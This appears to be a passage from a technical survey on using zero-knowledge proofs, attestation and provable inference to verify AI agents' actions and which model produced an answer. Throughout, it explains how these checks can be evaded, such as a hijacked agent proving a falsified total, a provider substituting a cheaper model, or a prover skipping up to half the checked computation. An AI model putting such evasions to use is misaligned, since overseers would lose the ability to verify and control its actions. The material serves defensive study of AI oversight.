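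Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. They are withholding their methods and name no algorithm, so readers can't tell from the statement whether a given proof system, such as Bulletproofs or Groth16, is safe. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, named the signature scheme HAWK and a shortened version of the cipher AES, so readers could tell whether the attacks concerned them.

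In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) examined a list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive networks to look for. The list includes pairing-based cryptography and most elliptic curves, but not RSA. Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Those would include Curve25519, which the Bulletproofs software in Gopalakrishna's system is built on. But the agency hadn't approved any of the listed algorithms for those networks anyway, so being on the list is weak evidence of a new attack.

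*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December the foundation behind the Ethereum blockchain urged users of Tornado Cash to withdraw their funds. Tornado Cash is a privacy service in which a user proves, with a zero-knowledge proof (a zkSNARK), that a withdrawal matches some earlier deposit without revealing which one. The foundation said that a cryptographic system used by such services is vulnerable to attacks from today's computers, but that the blockchain and ordinary wallets are safe. Ordinary wallets also rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so if the foundation is right, Valsorda's inference can't hold for every curve of that size.

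If somebody learned to compute discrete logarithms on the bank's curve, the old Pedersen commitments would still hide the customer's amounts, because hiding doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve. But the commitments would no longer be binding, so the bank could open the commitment to 80 as a commitment to 60 and give the auditor a valid proof that it had kept to the cap.

NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster. Those standards cover encryption keys and digital signatures, so they don't include a replacement for a range proof. A hash-based proof with hash-based commitments would avoid elliptic curves but would require sending the auditor many kilobytes instead of 544 bytes.

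## What do zero-knowledge proofs add to the checking of AI agents?

A zero-knowledge proof is useful when someone needs to know whether the payments followed the rule, but isn't allowed to see the payments or the rule and doesn't want to rely on the operator's word. The operator's own engine doesn't need such a proof because it can read the payment records.

### When an ordinary check is enough

Even o1Labs, which is building such proofs, recommends them in *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* only when three conditions all hold: someone who doesn't trust the operator needs convincing, the inputs are sensitive, and one agent hands work to others. The operator's own logs are enough if only the operator needs convincing, and a signed record is enough if the operator can disclose everything.

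The condition about handing on work seems too strict, since the article's main example has only one agent. In that example, a fund runs a trading agent for an investor who has set limits on its positions. At the end of the quarter, the investor wants to know whether the agent stayed within the limits the whole time. The fund won't show its positions because they would reveal its strategy to an investor who also backs its competitors.

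In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) built the same controls for agents twice, once with ordinary signatures and hashes and once with zero-knowledge tools. Both versions have the same nine security properties. The ordinary version takes 97 microseconds to verify, while the zero-knowledge version takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 140 times as long. The zero-knowledge version adds only privacy. For example, an agent can prove that it holds a certain permission without revealing its full list of tools, which might interest a competitor.

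Privacy can also be a legal duty. EU data protection law allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a given purpose, and a risk department that enforces a cap needs to know only whether the amount is within it.

### A gateway that checks proofs instead of data

Gopalakrishna built and timed a system for this situation, the Proof Gateway. In its main example, a trading agent wants to place an order for a client, and a risk agent has to confirm that the order is within the client's cap of 10 million dollars. The order is for 7.35 million dollars, but the risk agent never learns the amount.

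The company's governance team defines the rules and signs each one with its own key. The gateway checks the signature when the team publishes a rule and each time the gateway uses it. If agents could define their own rules, a hijacked agent would register a very high cap and then prove that it had stayed within it.

Every request starts at the gateway, which contains no language model. The gateway issues a one-time number and records the agents involved, the version of the rule that applies, and the pending order. Software next to the client's data commits to the amount and makes a range proof. The details of the request go into the Fiat–Shamir hash, so an agent can't reuse an earlier proof or attach the proof for a small order to a large one. When the team changes the cap, proofs made under the old version stop working.

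The gateway refuses any action that falls under a rule but arrives without a valid proof. This default is essential, because a proof can't restrain an agent that can place orders another way. Each decision then goes into a hash-chained log, as in *Proof of Execution*. The log holds commitments but no amounts, so an auditor can recheck a decision years later without seeing the client's data.

On one virtual processor, a proof for a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to verify, and was 608 bytes long. The paper presents these as the figures for a cap, but they match its measurements for a single range. A cap needs two ranges, one for the amount and one for the unspent allowance. By the paper's size formula, a combined proof would be 672 bytes long, and it would probably take about 12 milliseconds to make. Gopalakrishna allows 10 to 50 milliseconds for a check inside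 a tool call, so either proof would be fast enough.

Combining more statements into one proof saves space but only slightly reduces the prover's work. The 928-byte proof for sixteen values takes 13.7 milliseconds to verify, about half the time for sixteen separate proofs, but about 173 milliseconds to generate, compared with about 184 for the separate proofs. Gopalakrishna therefore suggests combining proofs in the background, not while an agent is waiting.

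The system behaved as intended in eleven experiments, with attacks that included altered proofs, reused proofs and rules signed with the wrong key. These experiments show that the software follows its design, but its security depends on the mathematics of Bulletproofs and on the assumption that nobody has compromised the gateway or the governance team's keys.

The gateway's example rule covers one order at a time, so two orders of 6 million dollars would both pass. To enforce the payments assistant's daily cap, the gateway would have to keep the commitments to the day's earlier payments and add them up, as the auditor did in the previous section. The proofs can't check the rule about personal data, because a judgement about a text doesn't reduce to a few equations. They also leave traffic visible, so someone watching the gateway can count the requests and tell from a burst of cap checks that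 a client is trading.

### A simulated result

An earlier design has no comparable measurements. *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) combines agent identities, encryption that should resist quantum computers, and zero-knowledge proofs that an action complies with a policy. The paper reports a median time of 2.79 seconds to generate a proof, but Adapala and Alugubelly generated no actual proofs. After trouble building a cryptographic library, they simulated 1,000 agents and drew each proof time from a log-normal distribution calibrated against published benchmarks. The median of that distribution is $e^{1.025} \approx 2.79$ seconds, so the reported median follows from the distribution they chose.

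The simulation also included 20,000 attacks, all of which reportedly failed. However, the simulated attackers never changed their approach after a refusal, and the cryptography was assumed to work. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a real system would resist attack.

### An approved request and an executed one

A proof tied to one request still doesn't control what happens after approval, a distinction that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) make formally in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*. Their proof is meant to establish that a particular agent made a particular request in a particular context, and that the request satisfies the policy. The agent's private attributes, such as its clearance, stay hidden. But the proof covers only the request that the agent committed to, so it remains valid even if the software then sends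 600 instead of 60.

Gopalakrishna's gateway has this problem too, since the program that places the order must place the one the proof refers to. A zero-knowledge proof can't ensure that it does, because the prover generates the proof before the order is placed. Another mechanism has to ensure it at that point, such as the program in *Proof of Execution* that is the only one with the key to the bank account.

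Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype with Groth16. Its circuit has 531 equations. A proof is 805 bytes and takes 352 milliseconds to make and 309 milliseconds to verify. The times include starting the command-line software, so they aren't comparable with the gateway's 1.0 millisecond.

The prototype covers only part of the model, leaving out the context, and it may tie the proof to the request less securely than described. Its circuit is supposed to check that the agent's plan matches a published SHA-256 hash, but computing that hash inside a circuit normally takes tens of thousands of equations. This circuit has only 531, so it probably takes the hash as given. If so, nothing ensures that the plan it tested is the one the hash identifies.

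Delegation adds another difficulty. Suppose the payments assistant passes work to three other agents, and each proves that it paid the landlord no more than 200. All three proofs can be valid even if the landlord has received 600 in total. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that each agent would also have to prove that it stayed within the authority delegated to it, but they leave the details to future work.

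### When the rule is secret

The gateway hides the data and publishes the rule, but sometimes the rule is sensitive too. A company that issues expense cards doesn't publish its fraud rules, because criminals would use them to avoid detection. But if it just signs the word "allowed", nobody else can tell whether it applied any rule.

Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026), in *ERC-8354*, propose a draft standard for this case on the Ethereum blockchain. The owner of the rules publishes a hash of them and, for each action, proves that the rules behind that hash give the answer "allow". The proof names the agent, the action and an expiry time, and works only once. Before carrying out the action, a program on the blockchain recomputes its identifier and refuses to proceed if this differs from the one in the proof.

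The circuit is a general interpreter that takes the rules as hidden input. A separate circuit for each set of rules would require new verification software after every change, which is impractical for fraud rules that change weekly. However, each proof takes more work with the interpreter than with a dedicated circuit.

A refusal comes with one of three reasons: a rule forbade the action, no rule permitted it, or the software couldn't evaluate the rules. Rashie's gateway doesn't distinguish between these cases.

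If a rule's only secret is a cap between 0 and 511, anyone can find the cap by hashing all 512 possible rules and seeing which hash matches. The draft therefore requires the owner to add random data to such rules before hashing them. The proofs reveal nothing about the rule beyond the verdicts, but an agent can still work out the cap from those. If it tries 256 first and then goes up or down according to each verdict, it needs only nine attempts.

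A valid proof also doesn't show that the rules are good. If the rules allowed every action, their owner could produce a valid proof for each one. Fatonie and colleagues state that nobody may treat a verdict as evidence that the policy behind it is safe.

### The number in the proof and the number at the bank

Suppose an attacker has taken over the payments assistant. The landlord has received 430, but the assistant commits to a total of 370 and proves that 370 plus 80 is at most 500. That is true, so the proof is valid, and the landlord ends up with 510. The proof shows that the committed number satisfies the rule, but it doesn't provide *source integrity*, the assurance that this number is the one in the bank's records.

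A better proof system can't fix this, because the number is already false when the proof begins. Somebody has to vouch for the number. Gopalakrishna prefers to put the proving software next to the records, so the agent never handles the number, and to have the record system sign the commitment. If that isn't practical, the record system can send the agent the number with a signature the agent can't forge. The agent then sees the number, but the other agents still don't.

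Both arrangements add the record system and its signing key to the trusted base. This is often reasonable for a customer's account, since everyone already relies on the bank's records. They don't help an auditor who suspects the bank itself, or when the records are wrong, as with the telephone payment that nobody had entered.

### Tying the proof to protected hardware

Gopalakrishna also proposes a way for a remote verifier to check which program read the records. The method uses an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. The hardware can sign an *attestation*, a statement that identifies the program in the enclave by a hash of its code, called its measurement. The program can include a short value of its own in the statement.

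For the spending cap, this would work as follows:

1. The gateway issues a one-time number for the request.
2. The program in the enclave reads the total from the bank's records and commits to it.
3. It hashes the commitment together with the rule, the one-time number and the payment's reference, and the hardware includes this hash in the attestation it signs.
4. The program makes the zero-knowledge proof, with a hash of the attestation as part of the Fiat–Shamir challenge.

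The attestation now refers to the commitment, and the proof refers to the attestation. If the two were sent together without these references, an attacker could combine a genuine attestation from one request with a proof about a false total from another. The governance team signs the expected measurement, just as it signs the cap, so an agent can't substitute a different program.

This adds the hardware, its maker's signing keys and the program in the enclave to the trusted base. The program's input also needs protection, because an enclave on Amazon's servers has no network connection of its own and receives the bank's data through the surrounding machine, which an attacker might control. The encrypted connection has to end inside the enclave, and the data used to recognise the bank has to be part of the measured program. Otherwise an attacker could give the right program a false record.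 Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but hasn't built it.

The construction has also never run on real protected hardware. Gopalakrishna tested it with a mock authority, a program that signs attestations with a key anyone can work out. The tests show that the software accepts matching pairs and rejects mismatched ones, but Gopalakrishna acknowledges that they do not establish security. They also do not show how much overhead real hardware would add. A real attestation would be several kilobytes, much larger than the proof, and every update to the program would change its measurement and require a new signature from the governance team.

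If the verifier trusts the enclave to read the total correctly, it could also let the enclave do the calculation and sign the answer, without a zero-knowledge proof. The proof still protects against an error in the enclave's comparison. But it doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge attestations, because that attacker can commit to a false total.

### Proving a solver's verdict

The spending cap fits into a small circuit. Larger policies need a solver, and the safer way to use one, as described earlier, is to allow an action only if the formula saying that it breaks the policy is unsatisfiable. Proving in zero knowledge that a formula is satisfiable is comparatively easy, because the prover commits to values that make it true and proves that they do. To show that the formula is unsatisfiable, the prover needs a proof that no such values exist.

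For formulas about true-or-false statements, solvers can write such proofs using one rule, *resolution*. From "A or X" and "B or not X", it derives "A or B". Suppose the user has revoked access and the assistant proposes an email. The formula has three parts:

- revoked
- not revoked, or not send
- send

Resolving the first two gives "not send". Resolving that with "send" leaves nothing, so the parts can't all be true and the email would break the rule.

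*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) introduced ZKUNSAT, which proves that a derivation of a contradiction exists without revealing it. The prover commits to each line of the derivation as a polynomial, so the verifier can check a resolution step by checking an equation between hidden polynomials. The verifier learns the number of steps and the size of the longest line. The prover and verifier have to exchange messages, so ZKUNSAT isn't a zkSNARK.

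Memory is the main limit. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, ran ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs for formulas from a 2002 solver competition. With 32 gigabytes of memory, it certified 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290. Solvers normally write several resolution steps as one chain, but ZKUNSAT has to store the result of every step. The new method keeps these chains and cuts or pads them all to the same length, because their real lengths would reveal something about the proof. With 16 steps per chain, it certified 357 proofs, taking up to about seven hours for each. The researchers chose old formulas because modern ones usually need much larger proofs.

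ZKUNSAT hides the derivation but not the formula. This is pointless for a small public rule, since an auditor who has the formula can run a solver. It is more useful when the formula is public but hard to solve, or when the derivation would reveal how a solver or a product works. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) notes that ZKUNSAT can't be applied directly to secret formulas.

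A private spending cap needs a more capable system, because the formula is secret and contains arithmetic. *ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks the kind of proof SMT solvers produce, about numbers as well as true-or-false statements, and can hide both the formula and the proof. It is about a thousand times more efficient than running an ordinary proof checker inside a general zero-knowledge system.

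### Proving a Lean theorem without showing the proof

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, in *zkPi*, do the same for Lean. The theorem is public, the Lean proof is secret, and the result is a zkSNARK of 240 bytes, whatever the length of the original proof. Making it is slow:

| Theorem | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|
| "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A" | 23 seconds |
| Pigeonhole principle, for any number of pigeons | 236 seconds |
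| A function removes duplicates from a list correctly | 25 minutes |
| A sorting program is correct | 49 minutes |

The sorting example also needed about five and a half hours of setup, although later proofs of similar size can reuse it. zkPi succeeded on 57.9% of a sample of theorems from Lean's standard library, taking less than about four and a half minutes to prove each one, and on 14.1% of a sample from mathlib, a much larger library of mathematics. Most failures came from running out of memory or time, or from Lean features that zkPi doesn't support. The verifier also learns upper limits on the size of the proof and certain definitions it uses.

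This suits a theorem that a company proves once per release, such as that its engine never allows a payment over the cap. The company could then keep the engine's code secret. For single transfers, a range proof makes more sense because it takes only a few milliseconds.

But the theorem in the duplicates example specifies only what the function must do, so the proof shows that the prover knows some correct function, not that a particular product contains it. A company could prove that it has a correct engine and run a different one. To rule this out, the theorem would have to identify the engine in use, for instance through a cryptographic commitment to its code.

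### What two companies offer

ICME Labs sells Preflight, a service that combines a solver with zero-knowledge proofs. According to its launch text on Product Hunt's *ICME API* page, Preflight compiles written policies into SMT-LIB, as the ARc paper does. A solver decides whether an action complies, and others can check a proof of the verdict in under a second without seeing the policy. Each check costs 10 cents. The text also claims protection in "over 99.9% of edge cases" but describes no test to support the figure.

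The proof comes from the company's own system, which Benno, Centelles and colleagues designed to prove that a neural network ran correctly (*Jolt Atlas*, 2026). The customer receives a proof that the check took place, along with the values extracted from the description of the action, according to PolicyLayer's catalogue entry for the service, *check_action*. If the software misreads "eighty" as 8 when it extracts those values, the solver will correctly approve a payment of 8, although the action was for 80.

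According to the same entry, a verdict of "satisfiable" allows an action. This is the less safe form of the query, unless the software first rejects actions with missing values.

o1Labs describes a system in which every action passes through an enforcement point, which checks it against a policy and issues a proof. Each proof can absorb earlier ones, so a job that involves several agents ends with a single short receipt. The company is careful about what this means: "You are not proving that the agent followed policy." The agent may propose anything, and the receipt shows that the enforcement point let only compliant actions through. The article gives no sizes or times.

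### Which step each proof covers

Even the best of these proofs covers only part of the path from a written rule to a payment.

| System | What the proof establishes | What somebody must establish separately |
|---|---|---|
| Proof Gateway | A committed amount is within a signed cap | The amount matches the records |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | A committed request satisfies the encoded policy | The software carries out that request |
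| ERC-8354 | Secret rules with a known hash allow this action | The rules are sensible |
| ZKUNSAT | A public formula is contradictory | The formula describes the real case |
| zkPi | A public theorem has a Lean proof | The theorem describes the software in use |
| ICME Preflight, by its own account | The solver check took place | The values match the action |
| o1Labs, by its own account | The enforcement point allowed only compliant actions | No action bypasses it |

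None of these proofs covers the translation of a prose rule into formal logic. If a customer meant any 24-hour period but the formal rule uses calendar days, the proofs will be valid but concern the wrong rule. o1Labs therefore wants a person to approve the compiled policy itself, because a plain-language summary could differ from it. ICME's service returns test scenarios for the customer to review, according to Drio's catalogue entry *icme-preflight MCP server*.

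Secrecy makes such errors harder to find. Anyone affected by a public rule can read it and notice that it resets at midnight, but only the owner of a secret rule can check the translation. Everyone else may have reason to doubt the owner.

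## Can a provider prove which model gave an answer?

The operator of the payments assistant rents its model from a provider and receives nothing but text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists what the operator can't tell from it: which model wrote the text, whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised, whether it cut the answer short, and whether it made any random choices as promised. A proof of *inference* (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) is meant to settle these questions. The statement to be proved is

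$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $W$ the model's weights, and $r$ a seed that determines any random choices. The provider publishes a commitment to $W$ once, in advance. Each proof shows that the committed weights produce $y$ from $x$ and $r$. To check a proof, the operator needs the prompt, the answer, the seed and the commitment, but not the weights.

### Turning the model into whole numbers

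Proof systems calculate exactly in a finite field, while language models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of the additions. The provider therefore has to define $F$ as a calculation with whole numbers. Suppose it keeps two decimal places. A weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.24 becomes 124. Their product is 4,588, which stands for 0.4588. Rounded to two places, this is 0.46, stored as 46. To prove that the rounding is right, the provider shows that $4588 = 100 \times 46 - 12$ and that the remainder, −12, lies between −50 and 49. The second step requires a range proof like the one for the spending cap.

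The numbers must also stay small enough not to wrap around in the field. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime near $2^{31}$. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about $2^{29}$, which still fits.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

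and suppose the provider claims a product $C$ with 51 in place of 50. The verifier doesn't have to recompute $AB$. It can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether $Cr = A(Br)$, a method known as Freivalds' algorithm. With $r = (2, 3)$:

$$Br = \begin{pmatrix} 28 \\ 38 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A(Br) = \begin{pmatrix} 104 \\ 236 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Cr = \begin{pmatrix} 104 \\ 239 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second entries differ, so the claim is false. The error of 1 in $C$ became an error of 3 because the test multiplied it by the second entry of $r$, so only a zero in that position would have hidden it. In general, if the entries of $r$ are chosen at random from a field of size $p$, the test misses an incorrect $C$ with probability at most $1/p$. The provider has to commit to $C$ before it learns $r$, or it could choose an error that cancels out.

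Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. But the verifier still has to read both matrices, and one of them contains the secret weights.

### The sum-check protocol

The *sum-check protocol* removes the need to read the matrices. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The entries of the three matrices are then values of three formulas:

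$$\tilde A(i,k) = 1 + 2i + k, \quad \tilde B(k,j) = 5 + 2k + j, \quad \tilde C(i,j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij$$

For example, $\tilde C(1,1) = 50$. The formulas also have values at points that don't correspond to any entry, and the rule for multiplying matrices still holds there:

$$\tilde C(i,j) = \tilde A(i,0)\,\tilde B(0,j) + \tilde A(i,1)\,\tilde B(1,j)$$

The verifier picks a random point, say $i = 2$ and $j = 3$. The true value is $5 \times 8 + 6 \times 10 = 100$. The false matrix, whose formula has $5ij$ in place of $4ij$, gives 106.

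An honest provider now sends the formula for one term of the sum, with $k$ left open:

$$g(k) = \tilde A(2,k)\,\tilde B(k,3) = (5+k)(8+2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k^2$$

The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$. It then picks a random $k$, say 4, and checks that $g(4) = 144$ equals $\tilde A(2,4) \times \tilde B(4,3) = 9 \times 16$.

A provider that falsely claims a total of 106 has to send a different formula, such as $43 + 18k + 2k^2$. It gives the required total, but at $k = 4$ it gives 147 instead of the correct value, which exposes the false claim. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so with a prime near $2^{31}$, a check at a random $k$ fails to detect the false formula about once in a billion times. Sable draws its random numbers from a larger field to make such failures much rarer.

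The verifier has now reduced a claim about a whole matrix to two values, 9 and 16. If $B$ contains the weights, the provider proves from the commitment that $\tilde B(4,3)$ is 16. $A$ is the output of the previous layer, so the 9 becomes the next claim to check. The procedure repeats layer by layer back to the prompt, which the verifier has. Larger matrices need more rounds, but only one for each binary digit of $k$, so a sum over 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The Fiat–Shamir method then turns the whole proof into a single message.

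### Tables for the other steps

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions such as ReLU or an exponential, which are hard to express as short polynomial equations. The provider can instead list every permitted input with its output in a table, and then prove that each pair it used appears there.

One way is to encode each pair as a single number. Let $f_i$ be the pairs used, $t_j$ the rows of the table, and $m_j$ the number of times the provider used row $j$. At a random point $\alpha$, the verifier checks

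$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha - f_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\alpha - t_j}$$

If the provider claimed that the ReLU of −1 is 1, the left side would contain a fraction with no match on the right, so the two sides would differ at almost every $\alpha$.

This argument can fail for large models. In a field of size $p$, adding a fraction to itself $p$ times gives zero, so a false pair used exactly $p$ times would disappear from the equation. A proof for 16,384 tokens in Sable makes about 720 billion lookups, while $p$ is only about 2 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 726 groups, each smaller than $p$.

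### What a proof costs

Solberg reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU to prove a run of GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. ZKTorch (2025) breaks a model into basic operations and uses a specialised proof for each, which made it up to six times as fast as a general-purpose framework.

For larger models, Solberg compares systems by proving time per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Two of the systems take a few minutes to prove that a model with many billions of parameters ran correctly on thousands of tokens.

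| System | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Processor | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve (2026) | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |

Newer processors explain part of the improvement over zkLLM. The systems also prove different things. zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights, but Sable does not. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

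A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model on Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version of the model on a standard serving program. At 2.50 dollars an hour for the processor, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source software in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of what FlashProve should detect: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user.

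Its test model is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that each token uses only part of the network, here about 17 billion parameters. The work of proving grows with the number of parameters used per token, and the software loads the weights in pieces, so a single H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can make the proofs.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the main measurements. The provider first takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and a client downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment. The prover then handles about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model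 on ordinary serving software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says this comparison uses the time the serving software takes to read a prompt. Writing a token takes longer than reading one, so the factor would probably be lower for long answers.

The rate of 110 tokens a second applies to 24 requests proved together, which takes almost four minutes. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 17.41 tokens a second for a single request, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. The assistant's operator would therefore have to hold each payment for more than a minute while the proof is generated and checked, or pay first and find out afterwards whether the right model proposed the payment.

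Each commitment also covers only a limited number of batches. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, after which the provider has to make a new commitment.

### One token per proof

By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of an answer, according to Solberg. It shows that the token is the model's most likely continuation of the text before it, but doesn't show who or what wrote that text. If an answer ends "pay the landlord 60", a proof about "60" shows that the model would continue "pay the landlord" that way, but not that the model wrote "pay the landlord". The prover produces 24 proofs every 223 seconds, so it checks one token about every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but uses a looser test that doesn't require each token to be the most likely one.

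Proof of a single token is also weak evidence against substitution, because different models often produce the same next token. Suppose the provider answers with a cheaper model whose token matches the committed model's four times out of five. When asked for a proof, the provider can run the committed model on the same text, and the proof will succeed whenever the tokens match. One check would then expose the substitution only one time in five.

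FlashProve has three other limits:

- A request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. An agent's instructions and tool descriptions alone can easily be longer than that.
- It does not check *sampling*, in which a model chooses the next token at random according to its probabilities. Commercial services usually work this way.
- It does not check that the answer is complete. If the model wrote "pay the landlord, but confirm the invoice first", the provider could deliver only "pay the landlord", and this would verify as a shorter reply.

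Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. It also covers sampling, with a seed that depends on a number the client supplies. If the provider could choose the seed, it could try different seeds until the model gave the answer it wanted, and still have a valid proof for that answer.

### What Anthropic proved in Lean

Anthropic's team stated FlashProve's protocol in Lean and proved that it is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so the release includes a faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct but doesn't prove it.

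Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that Anthropic doesn't promise they match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the release includes a visual tool to help.

The prover, the program that makes the proofs, has not been formally verified. This matters less for soundness, because a correct verifier rejects false statements however the prover behaves. But the prover also has to hide the model's weights. If it reused random numbers that should be fresh for each proof, every proof might still verify while gradually revealing the weights to clients. The provider therefore has to trust the prover, even though the client doesn't.

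### The model in the proof and the model in service

FlashProve and Sable both prove facts about a whole-number version of a model, not the floating-point version that a company would normally run. The most likely token in FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%, compared with about 5% and 6% for two ordinary 8-bit versions.

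This didn't make Sable's version much worse. It scored 81.8% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%. But a single different token can change everything after it. If a provider served the original model and tried to prove its answers with the whole-number version, many honest answers would have no proof. The provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version to customers, even if it is slower or less accurate.

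Song also objects that if honest proofs sometimes fail, the failures leak information over many requests, because whether a proof fails depends on hidden numbers inside the model. Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, avoids the whole-number version. The provider runs its normal software and records the intermediate results. A background program then picks random pieces of the computation and proves that each is right to within the expected rounding error. Each piece starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one piece to the next.

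Random checks catch large frauds but miss small ones. Song divides the checks into three groups of 105. If half of a computation is wrong, the probability that all 105 checks in a group miss it is $2^{-105}$, so even a provider that makes $2^{64}$ attempts has only about a $2^{-41}$ chance of success. But with these settings, a provider can always skip just under half of the computation and pass. Song argues that realistic frauds wouldn't stay just under this limit, since switching to a cheaper model makes every piece of the computation wrong. Lowering the tolerated share to 10% requires 2,073 checks instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the proving work.

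So far Song's evidence comes mostly from small models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. The argument that the latest version reveals nothing about the model's weights is still incomplete.

### A valid proof of a harmful answer

A proof of origin doesn't show that a payment is within the cap, that a stated balance is true or that advice is safe. It is more informative if an independent laboratory has tested the model and published the results alongside the commitment to the weights. Today a customer can't tell whether the model that answers is the one the laboratory tested. A proof of inference would show that it is, but the customer would still have to judge how well the test results predict the model's response to a new prompt.

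A provider could also put a rule into the statement. Let $G$ be a classifier that scores a text for personal data, with its own committed weights $V$. The provider would prove

$$y = F(W, x, r) \quad\text{and}\quad G(V, y) < 0.2$$

This shows that the approved model wrote the email and that the approved classifier gave it a score below 0.2. The extra computation could be small, because a classifier with 100 million parameters has less than 1% as many parameters as Maverick uses for each token. For the spending cap, the provider would replace $G$ with the ten equations from the range proof.

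The combined proof supports the claims about both the action and the model's identity, but only as far as the classifier is reliable. The provider could also generate many emails and submit the first one that passes, unless the statement fixes the seed and the prompt.

Often the classifier doesn't need a proof, because an operator that can read the email and download the classifier can run it in a fraction of a second. A proof is useful when either the classifier or the email is secret. The provider might hide the classifier so that attackers can't practise on it, or an auditor might have no right to read the emails. If the emails are secret, the provider would have to commit to them too, since FlashProve hides the weights but not the text.

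### Cheaper kinds of evidence

A verifier that has the weights can check an answer by running the model again. *TOPLOC* makes this faster and tolerates the small numerical differences between processors. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, and the verifier compares it with its own. In the paper's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for 1,024 tokens, compared with FlashProve's 18.78 megabytes. Song points out that the customer of a secret model can't repeat the calculation, because they have neither the weights nor any hidden instructions in the prompt. An auditor could repeat it if the provider trusted them with the weights.

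Attested hardware lets the provider keep the weights secret and run the model in floating point as usual. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern CPUs and some AI processors already support it. But anyone relying on the attestation must also trust the chip and its maker's keys. Song adds that it limits the provider to certain processors, which excludes others such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

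Proving only a random sample of answers also reduces the computation needed. FlashProve can generate proofs after the provider has delivered its answers, so an auditor can wait until then to choose which ones to check. If the provider used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers and the proofs for those always failed, checking 100 random answers would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. The proofs would take less than twenty minutes on one H100. If each proof covered only one token and the two models produced the same token four times out of five, the chance would fall to about 63%.

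### Use in verifying AI agreements

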